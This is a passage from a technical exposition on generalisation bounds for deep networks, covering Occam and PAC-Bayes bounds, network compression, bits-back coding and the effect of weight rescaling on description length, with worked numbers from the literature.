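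$$\mathrm{CE}(p) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant that depends on the language. The proof uses the fact that a classifier which beats guessing can compress the labels, and random labels almost never compress. With 50,000 random labels in ten classes, a classifier of 8,000 bits can hardly get below 2.19, when guessing scores 2.30.

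The average over all labellings is a strange standard. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone who has seen a million 1s in a row and has to predict the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, 0 is as good a guess as 1. Both Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems do not resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems, and that neural networks are biased towards the kind of simplicity that real data have.

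### How much of the reply is empirical

That reply contains two factual claims, one about data and one about networks. For the claim about data, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and on a range of tables from other fields. They added up the bits needed to encode the compressed network, the decompression program and the labels given the network's predictions. For both image datasets and most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, which would almost never happen if the labels were uniformly random.

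In their most striking test, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Convolutional networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the arrangement of pixels in these images is meaningless. The networks still learned the task, and Occam bounds computed from their compressed sizes came close to their measured test errors. This is good evidence that a code can be useful without being tailored to each subject.

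The evidence about language models is more indirect. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 (2020) gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested copies of the older GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. These also produced repetitive strings of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones. But this test measured complexity only by the length of the repeating unit, and a tendency to repeat symbols is very different from a tendency to find short image classifiers.

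The mathematics shows that learning is hopeless on typical random labels and that short hypotheses generalise when they fit. We know only from observation that the labels in real datasets compress and that training finds networks which compress them, and this could have turned out otherwise. The sample of datasets may also be biased. Sterkenburg cites an older textbook's suggestion that people tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails, and a dataset that no method can learn is unlikely to become a popular benchmark.

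The validity of the bound doesn't depend on any of these observations. The only requirement on the code is that someone fixed it before seeing the data. But the bound is useful only if the code gives short codewords to the networks that training finds on real data. No theorem guarantees this, but anyone can check it for a particular network by writing the network in the code and counting the bits. If the count is small and the training error is low, the bound gives a useful guarantee without assuming that the world is simple. A large count may mean that the network is complicated or that the code is a poor match for it.

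## Networks with quantised weights: counting bits and shrinking the count

A network is easy to encode if each weight can take only a limited set of values. With $b$ bits per weight, each weight has $2^b$ possible values, so a network with $N$ weights takes $bN$ bits to encode, and its architecture allows at most $2^{bN}$ settings. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) derives a bound from this count by the same steps as the Occam bound.

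For ordinary networks, the plain bit count is far too large to give a useful bound. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A million 8-bit weights take 8 million bits, which gives a bound of 7.4 on the gap, and cutting them to one bit each only lowers it to 2.6. To limit the gap to ten percentage points, the description can be only about 1,440 bits, enough for 180 8-bit weights.

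The binary-KL form tolerates longer descriptions, but it has a breaking point too. For a network with no training errors it gives, apart from the small term for $\delta$,

$$R(h) \le 1 - 2^{-L(h)/n}.$$

With ten classes, this reaches 90%, the error of random guessing, when $L(h) = n\log_2 10$, which is the length of a plain list of the training labels (about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10). So a network that fits its training set perfectly gets a useful guarantee only if its description is shorter than that list.

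### Pruning, rounding and coding

Engineers already had methods for shrinking networks to fit on small devices such as phones. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used these methods to compute generalisation bounds in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. Their first example was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They pruned it by setting all but 1.5% of the weights to zero. Then they rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits per weight plus a short codebook of the values. They recorded the positions of the remaining weights by encoding the distances between them.

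The result took 8.1 KB, or about 66,000 bits at 8,192 bits per KB. About 6,500 weights survived the pruning, and their values account for some 26,000 of those bits. Most of the rest must record where those weights are.

Zhou and colleagues then lowered the count without shrinking the file. LeNet-5 works almost as well with a little random noise added to its weights, so the file specifies the weights more precisely than necessary. A PAC-Bayes bound subtracts the bits used for the extra precision, but it applies to the noisy network instead of the one in the file. These bits came to 1.9 KB, which left an effective size of 6.23 KB and a bound of 46% on the error.

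The same method produced the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. Popular networks such as AlexNet, with 61 million weights, were too large, so Zhou and colleagues used a version of MobileNet, which was designed to be small. They pruned 67% of the weights and reached an effective size of 350 KB. The noisy network misclassified 35% of the training images, and the bound on its error for new images was 96.5%. Random guessing among a thousand classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The pruned network's measured error on held-out images was 40%.

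Even this result depended on the form of the bound. With the same size and training error, the square-root form gives an error limit of over 120%. Zhou and colleagues used Olivier Catoni's bound, which gives nearly the same numbers as the binary-KL form. They estimated that an ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if its effective size were 30 KB, less than a tenth of the size they achieved.

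They also proved a result in the other direction, that a learner's hypotheses must carry information about the training set if they overfit on average. This is because anyone who has one of these hypotheses can partly tell training examples from new ones by checking which ones it gets right. By the theorem, the entropy of the hypotheses, which is roughly their average length under the best possible code, is at least $n$ times a quantity that depends on the average training and test errors.

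Their experiment on this point is less clear-cut. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 several times, with a different proportion of random labels each time, and then pruned each trained network. Every network could lose half of its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, including the one trained on completely random labels. The networks trained with more random labels lost accuracy faster only when pruning was heavier. Being able to delete half of a network's weights is therefore little evidence that it has learned a general rule.

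### Training in a random subspace

Pruning spends many bits on positions. Lotfi and colleagues avoid this cost by giving the network few adjustable numbers in the first place. They write its $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the random starting weights, $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Training changes only $w$. All $D$ weights can still move, but only along $d$ directions picked at random. A random seed fixed in advance generates both $\theta_0$ and $P$, so a receiver can rebuild them and they add nothing to the description. Chunyuan Li and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure the difficulty of a task, since harder tasks need a larger $d$ before the network can fit the data.

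The method then rounds each entry of $w$ to the nearest of $k$ permitted values and continues training both $w$ and the permitted values. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not update $w$ through it. Training therefore computes gradients as if rounding left $w$ unchanged.

Finally, an arithmetic coder writes down the rounded list. It spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on a value that makes up a fraction $p$ of the entries, without rounding each codeword up to a whole bit. If the entropy of these fractions is $H$ bits, the length is at most

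$$\lceil dH \rceil + k\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d\rceil) + 2.$$

The first term is the number of bits used to encode the entries of $w$, and the second is the number used to encode the codebook, which takes 16 bits for each permitted value and $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ bits for how often that value occurs.

Suppose $w$ has 1,000 entries, with 7 permitted values and an entropy of 2.5 bits. The entries take 2,500 bits and the codebook takes $7 \times 26 = 182$, for a total of about 2,680 bits. The description must also include the settings, because Lotfi and colleagues tried many of them and kept the best. Their full grid had 4 learning rates, 18 sizes of $w$, 5 numbers of permitted values and 2 ways of initialising those values. Identifying one of these 720 combinations takes 10 bits, and making the code prefix-free adds about 24 more. With 50,000 examples, the square-root bound limits the gap between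 training and true error to about 0.14. If the network made no training errors, the zero-error form would limit its true error to under 4%.

The bounds below hold with 95% confidence, and the code does not depend on the training data. Bounds that use part of the training data to build the prior can be much tighter. The last column shows the results when Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random subspace with pruning and kept the rest of the method.

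| Dataset | Error of guessing | Entries in $w$ | Size | Bound on error | Bound with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 54.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90% | 3,500 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99.9% |
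| ImageNet | 99.9% | – | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | – |

The pruned and subspace networks differ most in size on CIFAR-10. The pruned network took 57.8 KB, nearly three times as much as the list of labels, while the subspace network took 1.2 KB.

These short descriptions make the networks less accurate. Lotfi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best bound for each dataset, and a network with more training errors can have a better bound if its description is enough bits shorter. Putting the sizes and bounds back into the binary-KL form gives estimated training errors of about 4% on MNIST, a third on CIFAR-10 and nearly three quarters on ImageNet, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network makes no training errors. On ImageNet, the description was almost eight times shorter than that of Zhou and colleagues, but the training error was about twice as high, and the bound improved by only three percentage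 points.

The method also works best with small networks, which is a problem for explaining why large ones generalise. When Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly, so their bounds were worse, even though wider networks tend to do better on new images. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a better compression method might remove this conflict.

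They also measured the length of the full message, which encodes the network and then the labels given the network's predictions. The shortest message was 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for the labels alone. It came from a wider network than the one with the best bound, which makes sense because removing a training error justifies more extra network bits under MDL than under the Occam bound.

### What makes a network compressible

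The bounds are loose, but they can still show whether description length changes when generalisation does. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by varying the data and architecture while keeping the compression method fixed.

They first compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, while a fully connected layer has a separate weight for each input-output pair. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had a shorter description for the same accuracy and a better bound. This is consistent with convolutional networks being known to do better on new images. The number of weights can't explain the difference, because it was about the same for both networks.

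Scrambling the pixels did not affect the fully connected network, since it never used their arrangement. The convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. So the description length depends on how well the architecture suits the data, and a convolutional architecture has no advantage when neighbouring pixels are unrelated.

Scrambling the pixels adds little complexity to the images in absolute terms. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and specifying one rearrangement of them takes about 8,800 bits. With those extra bits, a richer language could describe a good classifier as "unscramble the pixels, then apply this convolutional network". The code of Lotfi and colleagues cannot express this, so some of the added length comes from the code itself.

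Shuffling the labels had the most drastic effect, with bounds of 100% for both architectures at every subspace size. A small $w$ could not fit the labels, and when $w$ was large enough to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the training data. The counting argument for random labels implies that this must happen under any code fixed in advance, so the result is mainly a check that the method works.

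Lotfi and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one of the same type that had a built-in eightfold rotational symmetry, so that it treated a digit and a rotated copy of it in corresponding ways. Each had about 1.45 million weights. On 12,000 randomly rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and had the better bound. This advantage disappeared on ordinary upright digits. A symmetry in the architecture therefore shortens the description only when the data have the same symmetry.

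Lotfi and colleagues also lowered the bound for CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 35.1% by replacing the random $\theta_0$ with the weights of a network trained on ImageNet. The description shrank only from 1.2 KB to 1.0 KB, so most of the improvement came from a better fit. By the same back-calculation as before, the training error fell from about a third to about 14%. The code is legitimate because the ImageNet weights don't depend on the CIFAR-10 training set. However, the 1.0 KB covers only the changes made for CIFAR-10, not what the network learned from ImageNet, so the bound explains only why those changes generalise.

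### A guarantee for a different network

All of these bounds apply to the compressed network. Zhou and colleagues bounded the error of a pruned, rounded and noisy network, and Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network that could only move in a few thousand random directions. But the puzzle is about ordinary networks, whose weights can change freely during training. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, raise the same objection to bounds for large language models. A guarantee for a version of LLaMA 2 with 2-bit weights, for example, doesn't apply to the original model.

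The objection is serious because two networks can agree on the whole training set and disagree elsewhere. Suppose $g$ has a short description and a low training error, and $f$ matches $g$ on every training image but is wrong on every other image. Judged on the training set alone, $g$ is a perfect compressed copy of $f$. The Occam bound guarantees a low error for $g$, but the error of $f$ is close to 100%. A guarantee for $f$ therefore needs information about how the two networks compare on new images.

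Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, pointed this out themselves. Their theorem concerns a trained network $f$ and a compressed network $g$ with $q$ parameters, each of which can take $r$ values. If the scores that $g$ gives to the classes are within $\gamma$ of those of $f$ on every training image, then with high probability

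$$R(g) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training images on which $f$ fails to score the correct class more than $\gamma$ above every other class. The theorem uses the training performance of $f$ to bound the error of the compressed network $g$. Their first remark after the theorem is that it proves generalisation for $g$ and not for $f$. They add that the bound would extend to $f$ if the two networks had similar losses on all possible inputs, and leave this to future work.

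Arora and colleagues made a more lasting contribution by giving a reason why trained networks can be compressed at all. They took VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and added noise to the input of one layer, at 10% of the input's size. The noise had less and less effect as it passed through the later layers. Compression also introduces errors, and if those errors behave like random noise, the later layers will largely remove them. Arora and colleagues designed their compression method to produce such errors. The method compares each layer's weight matrix with a set of random matrices fixed in advance, stores only one number per comparison, and uses those numbers to rebuild an approximate version of the layer.

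The amount of compression varied widely between layers. One late layer had 2.36 million weights but an effective number of parameters of about 22,700, about 1% as many. The sixth layer had 590,000 weights and an effective number of 3.46 million, so the method increased the count almost sixfold. These counts leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. With 50,000 training images, 3.46 million parameters in a single layer is enough to make the bound vacuous. The bound was still many orders of magnitude better than earlier ones based on the sizes of the weights. The stability measurements also differed in the expected direction between a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

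Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, later extended the compression approach to the original network by bounding how much $f$ and $g$ can differ on new data. Bounding this difference directly brings back the complexity of the full architecture, which compression was supposed to avoid. They instead considered only pairs of networks that are already close to each other, and applied the result to networks whose weight matrices are nearly low-rank, meaning that much smaller matrices can approximate them well.

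*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) instead puts a stronger requirement on the compression method. The method can make random choices, but these must not depend on the data. For any input on which $f$ is sufficiently stable, in or outside the training set, the compressed network's output must be close to that of $f$ with probability at least $1 - 1/n$. The threshold for sufficient stability comes from the worst stability measurements on the training set. Because the requirement also covers new inputs, a guarantee for the compressed network carries over to $f$.

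They showed that a slight variation of the method of Arora and colleagues meets this requirement. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits in the compressed description divided by $n$, plus some small terms. Then

$$R(f) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\Delta + \sqrt{\hat R_\gamma(f)\,\Delta}\right).$$

If $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is zero, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\Delta$ instead of its square root, as in the zero-error form of the Occam bound. This answers the objection in principle, but Grønlund and colleagues don't compute the bound for any actual network. With the stability measurements that Arora and colleagues reported for VGG-19, $\Delta$ would be far above 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

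### Measuring the disagreement

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take a more direct approach and measure how often the two networks disagree. If $f$ gets an image wrong, then either $g$ gets it wrong too or the two networks give different answers. Therefore

$$R(f) \le R(g) + \Pr[f(x) \neq g(x)].$$

An Occam bound or a similar guarantee can limit the first term. The second term doesn't involve the correct labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. As long as nobody used these images to choose $f$ or $g$, the bound for a single fixed hypothesis applies. There are no conditions on the architecture of $f$ or how it was trained.

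Bazinet and colleagues applied this to a small convolutional network on MNIST and to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They tried several kinds of stand-in for $g$. The bounds hold with 99% confidence and cover the original, unmodified networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound using a compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound using a noisy network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
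| Bound using a network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Earlier computable bounds for unmodified networks were much worse. A bound based on weight sizes was about 300 million percent on MNIST, and Than and Phan's method gave 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10.

As guarantees, these bounds are a large improvement, and they show that the compressed-copy objection can be answered in practice with some spare unlabelled data. They are much less informative about description length. To make the compressed stand-in for CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on half of the training set in the ordinary way, then added a small correction and computed the bound on the other half. The correction took only about 250 bits, and they report that it improved the network marginally, if at all. Almost all of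 the learning happened in the first stage, which the 250 bits don't include. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) makes the same criticism of data splitting in general, that the bounds are valid but don't explain why the network from the first stage hasn't overfitted. The best bounds in the table come from training $g$ on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, without using description length at all.

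We can estimate the error bound using a stand-in whose whole description counts, such as the 1.2 KB network of Lotfi and colleagues. That network's own error bound on CIFAR-10 is 58.2%, and it misclassifies about a third of the training images. If it does no better on new images, it must disagree with ResNet-18 on at least a quarter of them, because ResNet-18 misclassifies only about 6%. The error bound for ResNet-18 would then be at least 84%, compared with 90% error for random guessing. On MNIST the same calculation gives a bound of at least 15%, which is a real guarantee but about thirty times the measured error.

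A more faithful copy would reduce the disagreement, but it would also need more bits. Bazinet and colleagues trained two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, then rounded their weights to 4 bits. With the better rounding method for each model, they could guarantee that the original's error was at most about 2 percentage points higher than the rounded copy's. But the rounded copies were still far too large for a non-vacuous Occam bound, even with hundreds of thousands of training examples.

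## Continuous weights: why a density is not a description length

In ordinary training, gradient descent treats each weight as a real number rather than choosing it from a short list of values. The usual priors for real numbers, such as the Gaussian, are densities, which give every exact value probability zero. Since description length is $-\log_2 P(h)$, any exact setting of the weights has infinite description length, and the Occam bound is vacuous for every network.

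### The missing precision

A density gives a probability only to a range of values. If the sender states a weight to the nearest multiple of $\varepsilon$, the matching range has a probability of about $p(w)\,\varepsilon$, so the length is

$$L(w) \approx -\log_2 p(w) - \log_2 \varepsilon.$$

Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 has a density of 0.352. Stating the weight to the nearest hundredth takes 8.2 bits, and stating it to the nearest thousandth takes 11.5 bits. Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits, so the total grows without limit.

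Without the last term, $-\log_2 p(w)$ is not a description length, because its value depends on the units of the weight. For a Gaussian prior it is the familiar penalty on squared weights, plus a constant, and in the example it equals 1.5 bits. Recording the same weight in thousandths changes it to 500, makes the density a thousand times lower, and raises the value to 11.5 bits. Recording it in thousands gives a density of 352 and a value of minus 8.5 bits.

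Other changes of coordinates can reverse which of two weights has the higher density. Suppose the weights are all positive and follow the right half of the same bell curve. A weight of 0.1 then has a higher density than a weight of 1. Storing the logarithm of each weight instead keeps the same prior distribution but multiplies the density at each point by the weight, so the weight of 1 now has the higher density.

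Computers store weights at finite precision, often 32 bits, so the description length is never infinite in practice. But at 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network again takes 53 million bits to describe, and most of those bits hardly affect its predictions. A better code would encode the weights only to the precision that the network needs.

### Sending a noisy weight

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed adding Gaussian noise to each weight and adjusting the amount of noise during training. The sender then transmits one random draw from a distribution $Q$ of acceptable weight settings. The number of bits this takes is given by the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to Wallace in 1990.

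Suppose two hypotheses, C and D, have codewords of 3 bits each and fit the data equally well. The sender uses 3 bits whichever one it sends, so it can use the choice to pass on one bit of an unrelated message, with C for 0 and D for 1. The receiver decodes the hypothesis and the data, works out that C and D were equally good, and reads off the extra bit. Sending the hypothesis therefore takes a net 2 bits, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ when $Q$ gives C and D a probability of one half each.

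With continuous weights, the sender draws $w$ from $Q$ at some very fine precision $\varepsilon$, using the bits of the unrelated message as the source of randomness. Sending $w$ with the prior's code costs $-\log_2(p(w)\varepsilon)$ bits. The sender then transmits the training labels, coded with the help of the network $w$. The receiver, who already has the images, now has the complete training set and can rerun the sender's training procedure to find $Q$. Knowing $Q$ and $w$, the receiver can recover the $-\log_2(q(w)\varepsilon)$ bits that selected $w$. The net cost is

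$$-\log_2\big(p(w)\,\varepsilon\big) + \log_2\big(q(w)\,\varepsilon\big) = \log_2\frac{q(w)}{p(w)},$$

and its average over $Q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The precision cancels. So do the units, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

The length of the whole message is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ plus the average number of bits needed for the labels given weights drawn from $Q$. More noise usually shortens the first part and lengthens the second. Hinton and van Camp trained small networks to minimise such a sum, with squared error as the data term. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later introduced a version that works for most architectures. Such codes are called variational codes.

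### The PAC-Bayes bound

The same divergence also gives a guarantee. Let $R(Q)$ be the true error of a predictor that draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction, and let $\hat R(Q)$ be its average training error. The PAC-Bayes bound, in a form due to Langford and Seeger, requires a prior $P$ fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ whose true error exceeds its training error satisfies

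$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

with the divergence in nats.

The union bound cannot handle a continuum of hypotheses, so the proof averages over the prior instead. For a fixed hypothesis, let $D(h)$ be $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h))$ if the training error is below the true error, and zero otherwise. The chance that $D(h)$ reaches $x$ is at most $e^{-nx}$, by the same inequality that gave the binary-KL form of the Occam bound. Large values are therefore so rare that the average of $e^{(n-1)D(h)}$ over training sets is at most

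$$1 + (n-1)\int_0^\infty e^{(n-1)x}\,e^{-nx}\,dx = n.$$

Since $P$ does not depend on the training set, this limit also holds when $h$ is a random draw from $P$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{(n-1)D(h)}\big] \le \frac{n}{\delta}.$$

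The next step moves from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $\varphi$ and every $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

Setting $\varphi = (n-1)D$ bounds the average of $D$ over $Q$. Because the binary divergence is convex, the divergence between the average errors is no larger than the average divergence, and the bound follows. $Q$ can depend on the training data because the inequality holds for every $Q$ at once.

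If $Q$ puts all its probability on one hypothesis with a finite description length, the divergence is $L(h)\ln 2$ and the result is almost the Occam bound. The extra $\ln n$ term is about 11 nats for 60,000 examples, which has the same effect as lengthening the description by 16 bits.

### What one weight costs

Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean $w_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$, and the posterior is Gaussian with mean $w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. The cost in nats is

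$$\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + (w-w_0)^2}{2\sigma_P^2} - \frac12.$$

If the noise is independent for each weight, the costs add up. Here is the cost in bits of a weight whose posterior mean is 0.5 away from the prior mean:

| Noise $\sigma_Q$ | Prior width 0.1 | Prior width 1 | Prior width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

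With a prior width of 1, raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.1 saves 3.3 bits, the same as dropping a decimal place. A prior of width 10 needs more bits because it spreads its probability over values the weight never takes. The prior of width 0.1 is far too narrow, since the weight is five standard deviations from its centre. Adding a lot of noise then increases the number of bits by sending many draws even further out.

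Weights that have no effect on the output can keep the prior as their posterior, so they need not add anything to the KL divergence, however many there are. But a million weights that do affect the output, at 2.8 bits each, would add 2.8 million bits. A useful bound for a large network therefore needs weights to contribute far less than one bit each on average.

### The 2017 bound on binary MNIST

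Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They varied one weight at a time to see how far it could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and set the noise accordingly. This does not work for large networks, where few weights have a noticeable effect on their own, so the test doesn't show how much noise all the weights can tolerate together.

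Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to choose the noise. They first trained a fully connected network normally, then adjusted each weight's mean and noise level and the width of the prior to minimise the noisy network's training loss plus a penalty from the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights. Its final width had to come from a list fixed in advance, and the bound included a small penalty for the choice, like the one for tuned compression settings.

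The task was a simplified MNIST with 55,000 training images, in which the network had only to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights had the lowest error bound, 16.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is 0.016 bits per weight. The noisy network's measured test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. Five other networks, the largest with 2.4 million weights, had bounds between 17.0% and 22.3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

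Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes this result as a milestone that revived interest in PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks. Later methods gave much tighter bounds on the same task, and Lotfi and colleagues list one of 2.2%.

The 16.1% guarantee covers a randomised network that draws fresh noise for every prediction. Dziugaite and Roy found that the original weights lay nearer to the centre of $Q$ than a typical draw, which makes it plausible that the original network generalises too. The bound doesn't prove this, because one exact setting of the weights has probability zero under $Q$ and could have a high error without affecting the average. Measuring how often the original and noisy networks disagree on unlabelled images can extend the guarantee to the original network.

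### One function, many prices

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to argue against the theory that flat minima generalise better. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance without raising the training loss much. Flat minima tolerate more noise, so by the bits-back argument they should need fewer bits.

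Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights of a network with one hidden layer can make the curvature of the loss around it arbitrarily large without changing the function it computes. They also showed that another measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region of low loss around a minimum, is infinite for every non-degenerate minimum. Neither curvature nor volume can therefore explain why one function generalises better than another.

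The KL divergence has a related problem. It stays the same if both $P$ and $Q$ are rewritten in new coordinates, but it can change when a network is rescaled, because rescaling moves $Q$ and not $P$. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, demonstrate this with a two-weight network, $f(x) = w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$. If both weights are 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence is 6.7 bits. Multiplying the first weight and its noise by 10, and dividing the second weight and its noise by 10, raises the divergence to 78 bits, even though each noisy draw computes the same function as before.

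Both numbers give valid bounds. The larger one only means that the code describes this function inefficiently. Since the PAC-Bayes bound holds for every $Q$ at once, we can rescale a network after training to minimise the divergence, and the bound needs no correction for the search. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that for Gaussian priors centred on zero, exactly one rescaling is best, and gave an algorithm that finds it by adjusting one unit at a time. On MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million, the algorithm typically cut the divergence to a quarter and the bound to a half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

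A more thorough solution is to describe the network by quantities that rescaling cannot change, such as the products of the weights along each path through the network. These stay the same because a factor of one tenth cancels every factor of 10. Rouchouse and colleagues showed that the PAC-Bayes bound still holds if these products, together with the signs of the weights, replace the weights. The resulting divergence is never larger than the one for the best rescaling, but it is impractical to compute except in toy cases, because products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian and many paths share weights. For quantised language models, *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) avoids the geometry of the weights altogether by adding up the prior probability of all implementations that have the same losses.

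Flatness may still be linked to generalisation among networks trained in the same way. Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp networks deliberately, and ordinary training might never reach them. The scale of the weights also affects training, since gradient flow (idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps) is not invariant to rescaling, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out. Any such link would depend on how training works, and a function's code length cannot establish it.

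### Where to centre the prior

Networks have other symmetries besides rescaling. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 600 units has $600!$ possible orderings. Dziugaite and Roy considered spreading $Q$ evenly over such equivalent copies. If these swaps also leave the prior unchanged, spreading $Q$ never increases the divergence and can reduce it by at most the logarithm of the number of copies. For 600 units that limit is about 3,240 nats, more than half their total of 5,144, but they had no practical way to calculate the actual reduction.

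They instead centred the prior on the random starting weights, which picks out one of the equivalent copies before training begins. This gave much better bounds than centring it on zero, where the penalty in the bound covers the starting weights as well as the changes made in training. Suppose the prior and the noise both have a width of 0.04, and a weight starts at 0.04, roughly the typical size in their networks, and stays there. The weight adds half a nat to the penalty if the prior is centred on zero and nothing if it is centred on the starting weights. For 471,000 such weights, the difference is about 235,000 nats.

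Both priors are legitimate, because neither depends on the training data. They give different divergences because the divergence mainly measures how far the trained weights are from a chosen point and how precisely they must be specified, not how simple the function is. If a network started close to a good but very complicated function, the divergence could be tiny. Similarly, the one-bit codeword gives a network chosen in advance a short description, however complicated its function is.

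### Long codes for good networks

A variational code can also be much longer than necessary. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several ways of using deep networks to compress the labels of image datasets. The variational codes compressed the labels surprisingly poorly, even though training directly minimised their length. A prequential code compressed the same labels far better.

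By a rough calculation from Dziugaite and Roy's figures for binary MNIST, their 600-unit noisy network takes about 7,400 bits, and correcting its 2.8% training error takes about 10,100 more. The total of 17,500 bits is about a third of the 55,000 needed to list the labels, but more than half of it is needed to correct errors. The noise introduced nearly all of these errors, since the original network got only 0.1% of the training images wrong.

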